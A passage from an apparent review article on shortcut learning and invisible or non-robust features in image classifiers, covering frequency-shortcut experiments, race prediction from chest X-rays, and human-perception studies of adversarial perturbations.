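Every image combined at least eight frequencies drawn at random. The probability of drawing a frequency at distance $r$ from the centre of the spectrum was proportional to $1/(r+1)$, which gives more weight to low frequencies, much as the spectra of photographs do.

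Shunxin Wang and colleagues tracked each class's F1 score, which is high only if a network finds most images of the class and rarely gives that label to other images. During the first 500 training steps of a ResNet-18, $C_3$ generally had the highest score in all four datasets, followed by $C_0$. This was true even when $C_3$ contained only the highest band. Three other networks gave similar results. They concluded that a classifier first learns whatever best distinguishes the classes, whatever its frequency band.

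The design does not rule out another explanation. When $b$ is the highest band, images of $C_3$ also lack the low frequencies that nearly every other image contains. A network could recognise the class by that absence, and it would then still be using low frequencies first. This would fit what Lin and colleagues found, that a band's energy largely determines how soon a network starts to use it.

The researchers also removed two of the four bands from the test images. Accuracy on $C_2$ changed by only one percentage point for the networks trained with $b=B_1$ and $b=B_4$. The full set of bands defines $C_2$, so these networks could identify the class without using all four.

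### Dominant frequencies in photographs

For photographs, the researchers used ImageNet-10, a selection of ten ImageNet classes. They first averaged the amplitude spectra of all images in each class $c$ to get $E_c(u,v)$, and then compared every class with the others at each frequency:

$$\mathrm{ADCS}^{c}(u,v)=\sum_{c'\neq c}\mathrm{sign}\big(E_{c}(u,v)-E_{c'}(u,v)\big).$$

With ten classes, this score runs from −9 for the class with the least energy to 9 for the class with the most. Zebra pictures scored high at middle and high frequencies. Hummingbird pictures had less energy than the other classes across almost the whole spectrum. The score reflects only which class has more energy, not how much more, so it can suggest possible cues but cannot show that a network uses them.

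A ResNet-18 learned the zebra and hummingbird classes early in training. The researchers tested it on low-pass and high-pass filtered images during the first 1,200 training steps. Its "zebra" predictions were correct more often than its predictions of other classes, and it correctly identified a larger share of hummingbird images than of images from other classes. The hummingbird result may partly reflect the test itself, because filtering removes energy from every image, which could lead the network to classify many of them as hummingbirds.

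To find out which frequencies the trained network relied on for each class, the researchers removed one frequency at a time from the images of that class and recorded how much the loss rose. They ranked the frequencies by this rise, then filtered the test images of all ten classes to keep only the top 5%. For the zebra class, for example, the true positive rate is the share of filtered zebra images that the network still classifies as zebras, and the false positive rate is the share of other filtered images that it classifies as zebras.

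The table shows both rates for a normally trained ResNet-18, and for one that also trained on stylised images, in which other textures replace the objects' own:

| Training and class | True positives, whole images | True positives, top 5% | False positives, whole images | False positives, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, zebra | 96% | 80% | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| Normal, container ship | 94% | 54% | 1.3% | 18.9% |
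| Normal, Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Normal, hummingbird | 94% | 40% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Stylised, Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 1.1% | 54.7% |

Shunxin Wang and colleagues say that a network uses a frequency shortcut for a class only if both rates are high on the filtered images. In the normally trained network, zebra and container ship meet this criterion and Siamese cat does not. Hummingbird does not meet it either, although the network learned that class early, so early learning does not imply that the final network depends on a few frequencies.

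A network can have a high true positive rate without using a shortcut, because the remaining frequencies may hold enough detail to tell a Siamese cat from everything else. In that case, the network should not classify other pictures as Siamese cats under the same filter, and the normally trained network did so for only 3.6% of them. The zebra filter produced more than three times as many false positives, because the network classified pictures as zebras based on something in those frequencies that many other pictures also contain.

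The false positive rate is not sufficient evidence by itself either. A network may give the same default answer to any badly degraded picture, which would raise both rates together. The gap between 80% and 11.8% makes this unlikely for zebras, but it is more plausible for the stylised network on Siamese cats, where the rates are 98% and 54.7%. The filter can also create a cue, because the most important frequencies often correspond to horizontal and vertical lines, and a filter that keeps mainly those frequencies will leave such lines in almost any photograph.

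Whether a class counts as having a frequency shortcut also depends on the cutoff. With only the top 1% of frequencies, the normally trained network recognised 84% of Siamese cats and had a false positive rate of 11.3%. Those rates are nearly the same as the zebra's at 5%, so Siamese cat would also count at the 1% cutoff. The researchers set no numerical threshold for either rate.

Some of these cues seem to come from the data rather than from one network. When the researchers tested a vision transformer with the frequencies they had selected for the stylised ResNet-18, it recognised 92% of container ships, with 25% false positives, and 82% of Siamese cats, with 22% false positives. Using a larger network did not eliminate shortcuts. ResNet-50 had little left of the zebra shortcut, recognising 16% of zebras with 5% false positives, but it had one for airliners, recognising 54% with 22% false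 positives.

These shortcuts are often easy to see. Zebra stripes, for example, are a texture at middle and high frequencies. Pictures of Siamese cats have more low-frequency energy than pictures of other classes, and the researchers describe the stylised network's shortcut for them as a shape shortcut.

### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture tasks

Şirin and colleagues found an even simpler cue, the average colour of a picture, in their texture tasks. They sorted the coefficients of the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, into groups of rising frequency. The first group contains one coefficient per colour channel, which represents the channel's average brightness. Networks did better when retrained without the lowest frequencies.

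Şirin and colleagues removed one group at a time from the test images and attributed the fall in accuracy to that group. The first group accounted for 28% of the accuracy on ground surfaces and 24% on tissue samples. These figures may overstate its importance, because the networks were never trained on images without an average colour.

Retraining avoids that problem. The researchers removed the first group, and with it the average colour, from both training and test images of ground surfaces. They then trained ResNet-50 with six settings of the standard optimiser, and mean accuracy rose from 69% to 76%.

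Şirin and colleagues cite two theoretical explanations for why a network would learn the worse cue:

- A simple cue has the same relation to the label in every example, so all the examples push its weight in the same direction. Examples of a complex cue push in different directions and partly cancel out.
- In gradient starvation, a strong cue reduces how much the network learns from the others. Once the strong cue gives the right answer on most training images, little error remains from which to learn anything else.

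Because the networks relied on low frequencies, artificial fog reduced their accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, while Gaussian blur, which mainly removes high frequencies, had little effect. Retraining without the lowest frequencies raised accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. Its effect on blurred images varied because the retrained networks used better cues, but blur removes those cues. The 2019 comment described the same kind of trade-off for adversarial training.

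The remedy failed for two vision transformers on fabrics, and it sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP. The researchers left CLIP itself unchanged and trained only a final layer, so the encoder could not learn other cues. The CLIP result therefore shows that the classifier depends on low frequencies, but not whether they are a shortcut.

Şirin and colleagues use the word "shortcut" more broadly than Geirhos and colleagues, for whom a shortcut does well on in-distribution images. In the texture tasks, the preferred cue lowered accuracy even on those images.

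These results and the Siamese cat example show that a frequency shortcut does not have to be high-frequency or invisible, so finding one is not evidence that a network uses patterns people cannot see. A network can also use such patterns without taking a shortcut.

### Whether a sufficient cue is a wrong one

The test with the top 5% of frequencies shows that a small part of an image can be enough for a network's answer, and this is common. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, choosing pixels that kept a trained network confident. The networks classified these remnants as accurately as whole images, although people could make out nothing in them. New networks trained only on such remnants lost little accuracy on the remnants of test images.

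The researchers regard this as a pathology but acknowledge that the patterns are statistically valid in the benchmark. Some of the new networks' accuracy may come from how the pixels were selected, because the first network's answer determines which pixels are kept, and their arrangement can reveal that answer. The zebra test guards against this by applying one class's filter to every class, which is another reason to report false positives.

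Carter and colleagues also tried the remnants on other networks. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of its own remnants correctly, but a second, separately trained ResNet-18 classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Many different fragments of a picture can evidently be enough, each for a different network. A network that can answer from one fragment may also use the rest of the picture when it has it.

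Even when a network does use a cue, the cue may be valid. Stripes are part of what a zebra looks like, and people use them too. They mislead only if the network uses nothing else, as when the ResNet-18 of Shunxin Wang and colleagues confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra". By contrast, Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The token has nothing to do with the disease, and the detector did badly on scans from new hospitals.

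The researchers looked for wider harm with a new test set of drawings, paintings, toys and similar images, which replaced each class with a related one. They counted an answer as correct if it named the original class. Their ResNet-18 gave the expected answer for 37% of images on average but for only 3% of horses, which stood in for zebras. They took this as a sign that the network had learned stripes instead of the animal's shape. But stripes are the most obvious difference between a zebra and a horse, so failing to label a horse as a zebra is not clearly a mistake.

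They also argued that a shortcut can create an illusion of generalization when the new images contain the same cue. Fishing vessels, which have textures like those of container ships, scored above average in five of the six networks. Tabby cats, which stood in for Siamese cats, scored above average only in the stylised network, by less than half a percentage point.

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) say that frequency shortcuts can help a network both in and out of distribution if they do not stop it from learning other cues. They identify shortcuts by the true positive rate alone.

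Retraining a network without a cue can test whether that cue crowds out better ones. Accuracy rose when this was done on images of ground surfaces, which is better evidence of a harmful shortcut than any of the sufficiency tests. Şirin and colleagues found that removing the lowest frequencies from galaxy and satellite images lowered accuracy by about 1% on ordinary test images but raised it by up to 3 to 7% on corrupted ones. Whether those low frequencies count as a shortcut therefore depends on whether the classifier is supposed to work in poor conditions such as fog.

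## The view that invisible features are legitimate signal

People who defend invisible features also judge a cue by the classifier's task. If the task is to predict the label, they argue, a pattern that predicts it is legitimate signal even if nobody can see it.

### The charge of human preference

The argument builds on the remark by Ilyas and colleagues that tails and ears are not special to a classifier. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on an online forum, calls a high-frequency pattern that people don't notice "fair game" for telling classes apart.

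Anyone who calls such a pattern spurious therefore needs a further premise about which features should count. For example, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as a model's reliance on spurious features instead of relevant ones, so applying the definition requires already knowing which features are relevant.

Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* to find out what researchers mean by "spurious". In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal, but only 12 of the papers used a causal definition. Far more used the word for correlations that fail to generalize (126), are irrelevant to the task (104), do harm (80) or wouldn't be used by a person (53). Some papers used it in more than one of these senses.

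Explicit appeals to human likeness are fairly uncommon, but human preferences can also enter through judgements of relevance. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the photograph is labelled "tench" and the list of classes has no "angler". Nothing in the photograph itself makes the fish more relevant than the angler.

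In *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) argues that a network's classification of an adversarial example may not be a mistake. The features behind it are predictively valid, and people may fail to use them only because their perception is less acute. Buckner has also compared the situation to colour vision. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people cannot.

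Medicine offers practical examples. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites networks that predict blood pressure and smoking status from photographs of the retina, and others that predict patients' pain from knee X-rays. Nobody had known of these associations, and it would be odd to discard them for that reason. (They may not be invisible, however. People might learn to see some of them once they know where to look.)

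Buckner's argument about adversarial examples relies on the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, so it applies only where a perturbation carries useful features. It does not cover Nakkiran's adversarial examples, because a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the target classes.

### Signal, noise and artefacts

In 2020 Buckner proposed a more cautious position. Others in the debate had assumed that non-robust features are either real patterns in the data or noise, but Buckner argued that they could also be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument or a processing method interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to change pitch as the train passes. The change misleads a naive listener, but someone who understands the Doppler effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

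Buckner also cites the ripples that a sharp frequency cutoff leaves beside an edge. They show where the edge is but give the wrong brightness around it. In a heart recording, such ripples might help to pick out the phases of a beat, but they could cause serious errors if someone used the same recording to set a pacemaker's voltage. An artefact can inform or mislead, depending on what it is used for and whether the user knows its origin.

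Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", so observations alone don't explain why science should prefer green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had tuned human perception to features worth tracking. But he also expected mature sciences to outgrow the categories that come naturally to people, so a feature isn't disqualified just because it seems strange to us.

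Buckner recommends sorting non-robust features by type and finding out which architectures and settings produce each type. Another suggestion is to train many different networks on the same data and put more trust in features that all of them learn. Stevinson and colleagues found that separately trained networks can share a weakness, so agreement between networks is weaker evidence than it looks.

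Later philosophers have mostly accepted that such features can be useful and have asked what follows for science. Boge's *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024) starts with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Boge worries about the opposite case, where a network succeeds because it has found something real that people have no concept for. Scientists would then have accurate predictions that they could not explain or build on.

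Boge illustrates the difficulty with a network that learned to predict the motion of a damped pendulum. Of the three units in its narrowest layer, one tracked the damping constant, one tracked the spring constant, and the third stayed almost idle. The researchers could recognise this because they already knew which two constants to plot against the units. In a field where nobody knows the right variables, such units would be hard to interpret. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* similarly argues that a network gives people explanatory understanding only under conditions that are difficult to meet.

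These replies limit what scientists can learn from invisible features, but they are no reason to think that a classifier using those features is less accurate.

### Four tests of legitimacy

Much of the disagreement comes from applying different tests to the same feature:

1. The feature predicts the label on new samples from the same source.
2. It stays predictive under the shifts that matter for the classifier's use.
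3. The property being classified causes it.
4. It is what the designer intended the classifier to use.

The first test matches Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful feature, and the shortcut view adds the second. The third is close to the statistical meaning of "not spurious". The fourth covers most complaints about relevance and human likeness. Whether people can see the feature can affect only the fourth test, and only if the designer wanted a visible feature.

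An example from Bell and Wang shows how the tests can disagree. The moon's phase affects both the tidal range and how bright the night gets. Suppose someone predicts the tidal range from each night's peak brightness. The prediction works on new nights, so it passes the first test. It passes the second if the shift that matters is a change of year, but fails if the method has to work under heavy cloud. It fails the third because tides don't make the sky brighter. The fourth depends on the user, since a harbour master who only wants a forecast might be content, while an oceanographer who wants a model of moving water would not.

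### Non-robust features in biomedical images

Mouton and colleagues applied the first two tests to medical images. Their five datasets, from the MedMNIST collection, contain tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and used a wide residual network with no pretraining.

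To isolate the non-robust features, they used the random-label design of Ilyas and colleagues. They altered only the training images that the first network classified correctly, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent and changing no pixel value by more than 4/255.

The networks trained on these adversarial examples scored above chance on all five ordinary test sets. Doubling the perturbation limit to 8/255 changed individual scores but not the overall pattern.

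For comparison, the researchers trained robust models with a loss that penalises any change in the output under attack:

$$\ell\big(y,f(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^\star)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far the worst perturbation $\delta^\star$ moves the predicted probabilities, and they set its weight $\beta$ to 5. They then tested all the models on corrupted versions of the test images, with added noise, blur, changed contrast, JPEG compression and other alterations. These are the balanced accuracies they report for two of the datasets:

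| Dataset | Standard model, ordinary images | Robust model, ordinary images | Standard model, corrupted images | Robust model, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

OctMNIST has four classes, so the standard model was hardly better than guessing on the corrupted scans. Across the five datasets, discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points, but raised it on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Networks trained only on non-robust features mostly fell to just above chance on corrupted images.

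In these datasets, non-robust features generally pass the first test and fail the second, at least for this kind of shift. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice of model should depend on where it will be used. The comparison favours the robust models, because noise and blur directly affect faint patterns and adversarial training teaches models to tolerate small pixel changes. The researchers did not train the standard models on corrupted images, which they say might have narrowed the gap. They also had no images from independent sources, so the results don't show how the models would perform at a new hospital.

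The chest X-rays are an exception. The network trained only on non-robust features came within about two points of the robust model on ordinary images, and it also did well on corrupted ones. Perhaps features that an attacker can flip still remain predictive under ordinary noise. But the target labels were random, so the leakage of robust features that Goh described could also explain the result.

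### Recorded race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes features that are also invisible to experts but much less fragile. The researchers trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three sets of chest X-rays, each from 53,000 to 91,000 patients. They scored the networks by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained on one dataset and tested on another scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

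Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from medical images, and the researchers could not find out how the networks did so. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the recorded diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together with 0.65. The researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, but the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. In most cases, a ninth of the image was almost as useful as the whole image.

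Filtering didn't locate the cue either. Low-pass filtering markedly reduced performance only when it kept just a circle of about ten coefficients in diameter. Networks trained on high-pass images still did well when the filter had removed a circle 100 coefficients across, which left images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. The information seems to be present at every spatial frequency, so it illustrates invisible features better than high-frequency ones. Noise and blur weakened the cue but did not erase it, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones.

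This cue passes the first test as a predictor of recorded race, and it passes the second across hospitals. The third is harder to judge because Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, so a physical pattern in an X-ray must be connected to it through something else. Research on other kinds of scan suggests what that connection might be. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given heart ultrasound videos predicted race less accurately, did not generalize well to other institutions, and seemed to rely on known confounders. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks given heart MRI scans responded most to fat under the skin and image artefacts, outside the heart.

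*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links part of the effect to how the images were taken, which would make the cue partly an artefact in Buckner's sense. The cue is unlikely to be only a difference between hospitals or machines, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks still worked when trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment. But settings could vary from patient to patient on one machine.

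The tests again give different results when the classifier's task is diagnosis. Suppose that doctors tend to miss a disease in one group of patients. A pattern that reveals group membership would then help predict the recorded diagnosis at every hospital where doctors have the same habit. It would pass the first two tests, yet the disease did not cause it and no designer would want it. MIT News (2024) describes evidence that this concern is realistic. The models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance between groups. High accuracy on recorded labels, even at several hospitals, is therefore not enough to make an invisible cue acceptable.

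### Whether people can audit what they cannot see

A doctor can compare a shadow on a lung with what they know about anatomy, but they can't do that with a pattern that looks like noise. Mouton and colleagues think non-robust features probably make a model less trustworthy for this reason, although they don't know whether clinicians would prefer an interpretable model to a more accurate one.

Buckner replies that people's decisions are opaque too. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose an option and the experimenter secretly hands them a different one. Most then explain why they chose the one they were handed. In another study, people watched a program play the video game Frogger and preferred explanations modelled on human commentary to ones closer to the real causes of its moves. An explanation that people can follow may therefore be a poor check on how a decision was made.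 Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that full transparency may be too much to demand of AI in science, because conclusions from purely human research are also uncertain.

These replies show that being able to see a cue does not guarantee a good audit. It is not always necessary either, since anyone with suitable data can measure a model's errors at each hospital or in each patient group. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits by race, sex and age.

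But an audit of this kind covers only the conditions that someone thought to test, and failures are easier to anticipate when the cue is visible. Anyone who knows that a network recognises zebras by their stripes can guess that striped clothes will fool it. There is no comparable way to guess where an invisible cue will fail until someone finds out where it comes from. Knowing the origin can be enough for a remedy. In the 2024 work on chest X-rays, mitigating the effect of acquisition parameters also reduced underdiagnosis bias.

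## Whether people can see the features that networks use

People might not respond to a pattern that a network uses because it is too faint for them to see, or because they see it but ignore it when they recognise objects. Experiments on human vision suggest that both happen, although the debate over invisible features assumes that people can't see them.

### Contrast, viewing distance and time

The contrast of a striped pattern is the difference between its brightest point and its average brightness, divided by the average. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the lowest contrast that people can detect, so if that contrast is 1%, the sensitivity is 100. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak of human sensitivity at 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle. The eye's optics reduce sensitivity to finer patterns.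 Nerve cells that inhibit their neighbours reduce sensitivity to coarser ones, which helps people ignore gradual changes in lighting.

This scale uses visual angle, so it depends on viewing distance. On a typical modern monitor, a 224-pixel image covers 3.7 degrees, so its finest wave, which has 112 cycles, has 30 cycles per degree. If the viewer enlarges the image until it covers 14 degrees, the same wave has 8 cycles per degree and is much easier to see.

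The sensitivity curve describes only patterns near the limit of visibility. Well above that limit, patterns with the same physical contrast look about equally strong whatever their frequency. So low contrast, rather than high frequency, made Yin and colleagues' high-pass images hard to see before rescaling.

A pattern is also harder to see on top of another pattern of similar frequency and direction, so the same perturbation may be visible against a clear sky but invisible on grass. On a plain background, people can notice very small changes. Cai and colleagues had to give their models unrounded pixel values because the brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image are often larger than the smallest change people can see.

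Viewing time also affects what people can see. Sharp vision covers only about the central five degrees of the visual field, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. People normally move their eyes to inspect the rest of a picture, but they can't do this if the picture appears for a fraction of a second.

Cai and colleagues measured how much faint patterns changed the outputs of 45 pretrained image encoders, and found that the encoders tended to be less sensitive to low contrast than people are. This measure may understate the encoders' sensitivity, because a classifier might still use a very small change in an encoder's output.

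### The frequencies people use to recognise objects

Critical band masking measures which frequencies an observer relies on. The experimenter adds noise in one narrow frequency band at a time and records how much recognition worsens. If noise in a band makes the observer fail, the observer was relying on that band.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied this method to 14 people and 76 networks. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, cut the contrast to 20%, and added noise of four strengths in seven frequency bands, each one octave wide. Observers sorted the pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck, with no time limit for the people. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to these thresholds and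 took its width at half height as the observer's bandwidth.

People recognized images using a 1.0-octave band of middle frequencies, roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks used wider bands, from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise above or below the human band therefore impaired the networks' recognition but not people's.

People can still see those frequencies. Strong coarse noise is obvious, but people recognise the object in spite of it. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction with a brain-imaging study of ten volunteers. Along the brain's object-recognition pathway, the range of noise frequencies that produced a response widened from 2 octaves in the first visual area to 5 in the last. But the range that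 made it harder to tell from the brain activity which scene a person was viewing stayed at about 2 octaves throughout. The 2026 paper gives people's own bandwidth as 1.5 octaves and that of typical networks as about four, so the gap is smaller than in the 2023 figures but still large.

The 2023 study also compared bandwidth with shape bias. Researchers measure shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and count how often an observer answers by shape. People answer by shape 99% of the time. Networks with narrower bands had more shape bias, and bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks. Adding the band's centre and the peak sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%.

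The same three measures explained 66% of the variation in adversarial robustness, but only among the adversarially trained networks, where the more robust networks had wider bands. Those networks were versions of one ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, so anything that changes steadily with the amount of training would correlate with robustness. The result is good evidence that adversarial training widens the band, but it gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that a narrower band might make networks more robust.

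Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested that suggestion in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. Among networks trained to imitate human brain activity and several control networks, reliance on the human band had a correlation of 0.98 with improvements in robustness. The researchers then trained other networks to rely on the human band by scrambling the rest of the spectrum in 30% or 50% of the training images. These networks shifted towards that band but became less robust, and the loss was greater at 50%. A shift towards low frequencies improved robustness only modestly. Reliance on the human band therefore doesn't seem to explain why the brain-guided networks are robust.

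Not all networks have a wide band. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, ran the masking test on more than 1,200 models and found one with a bandwidth of 0.83 octaves, narrower than the human figure. Its shape bias was 56%, so a model can have a band as narrow as people's and still rely far more on texture than people do.

### Perturbations shown for a fraction of a second

Masking shows which frequencies people need, but not whether they respond to the patterns in adversarial perturbations. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and added a layer to the networks that imitates how the eye blurs the edges of its view. Participants saw a picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and chose between two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). The perturbations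 changed pixels by 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People could notice changes this large, but with unlimited time they could generally still recognise the original object.

As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped perturbations had the same strength and texture, but changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Participants made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, in which errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

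One objection is that an upright perturbation lines up with the picture and may hide the parts people need. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was still higher with upright perturbations, at 13.5% against 8.9%.

Another part of the 2018 experiment is less open to this objection. Elsayed and colleagues took pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane, and perturbed them towards one of the two available answers. If the perturbation only hid detail, people should have picked each answer half the time. They picked the target class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The effect was clear in the faster responses but not significant in the slowest third.

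### Guessing a network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a network had given to an image. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 participants, on five published sets of adversarial images. These included nonsense patterns that networks confidently classify as objects. Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people agreed with it:

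| Images and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns, all 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
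| Photographs with a small noisy patch, network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface texture, network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures suggest very different levels of agreement. In the test with 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this method would give blindfolded participants a score of 45%. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on as many as half the images.

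They also showed that agreement depends on which wrong answers people are offered. For an orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", chosen because these can also contain an orange curve. Across ten such images, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the chance level of 25%, compared with 50% when the alternatives were chosen at random. People seem to have used colours and outlines to eliminate unlikely answers, without recognising the object in the network's label.

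This test is demanding because the researchers chose tempting alternatives. The network had given its label with over 99% confidence when all 1,000 classes were available, but the images were made to produce that confidence. The comparison shows that the evidence the network used was not enough for people, though they may still have found some meaning in the images.

Most of the alterations in these experiments were visible, so we can learn little from them about faint changes spread over a whole photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher such changes, and suggested that the reason might be the limits of the eye rather than the way people classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the limits of the eye can't be the main explanation for the difference between people and networks, because networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, which people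 see well. In their view, networks often rely on features that people can see but ignore.

### Faint perturbations with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps without a time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Because both versions showed the same object, the object itself could not decide the answer. Three experiments, each with about 390 people, used different comparisons:

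- One version was perturbed to look more like its true class to a network, and the other to look less like it. A perturbation could affect this choice simply by sharpening or blurring the picture.
- One version had a perturbation towards a wrong class, and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. The first looked more distorted, though a control experiment suggested that people did not choose on that basis.
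- The versions had perturbations towards two different wrong classes, and the researchers asked about each class in turn. People's answers changed with the question, which a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain. The question was an odd one, however, since it could mean asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

In all three experiments, people favoured the same version as the networks about 53% to 57% of the time, averaged over the four perturbation sizes, where chance is 50%. The effect was reliable even at two brightness steps, which is about the average change per pixel value in Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

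The effect is much weaker in people than in networks. With two-step perturbations in the third experiment, people gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations gave it 85.3% of the time. An observer who guessed whenever they didn't follow the perturbation would have to follow it on 4% of trials to score 52%, and on about 71% to score 85.3%. Inattention probably lowered the human figure somewhat. But people made relatively few errors when classifying a single perturbed image, even at 16 steps, so the perturbations rarely outweighed the visible object.

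People can therefore respond above chance even if they and the networks rely on the same pattern to very different degrees. The above-chance response does support the view that some perturbations contain real features of the target class, since people did not learn to recognise cats from these networks. But the researchers made the perturbations with several networks at once, which favours features that networks share. The result may not extend to perturbations like Nakkiran's, which exploit the quirks of a single network.

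It also doesn't show that people respond to patterns they can't see. In another experiment, with 16-step perturbations, participants preferred those made with transformers to those made with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, so people may have been responding to faint but visible structure. To settle the question, researchers would have to test separately whether people can detect each perturbation. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes a pilot experiment of this kind, which confirmed that the paper's smallest perturbations were below the threshold at which people notice noise.

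### Disagreements about clearly visible images

If invisible features were the only difference between people and networks, robust models should classify visible images much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using four adversarially trained ImageNet models. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one model called a lion and the other called a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

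Each model predicted people's choices on its own pictures with 49% to 51% accuracy, while the majority answer of other participants was 85% to 87% accurate. The models' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models matches any given answer, so the informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others.

A comparison with 17 other robust models avoids this problem, because the researchers did not use those models to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. The researchers still chose pictures that were hard for robust models, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs. But poor eyesight can't explain the gap, because people saw the pictures well enough to classify them consistently.

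## Whether the features still predict under new data and other training objectives

A pattern that people can't see supports the signal view if it still predicts the label when conditions change, and the shortcut view if it doesn't. The earlier evidence is mixed. Networks trained on non-robust features stayed above chance on the closely matched CIFAR-10.1 photographs but mostly fell to near chance on noisy or blurred medical images. Researchers have since tried two larger changes, training networks for a different objective and testing ImageNet models on corrupted photographs and on drawings.

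### Training without labels

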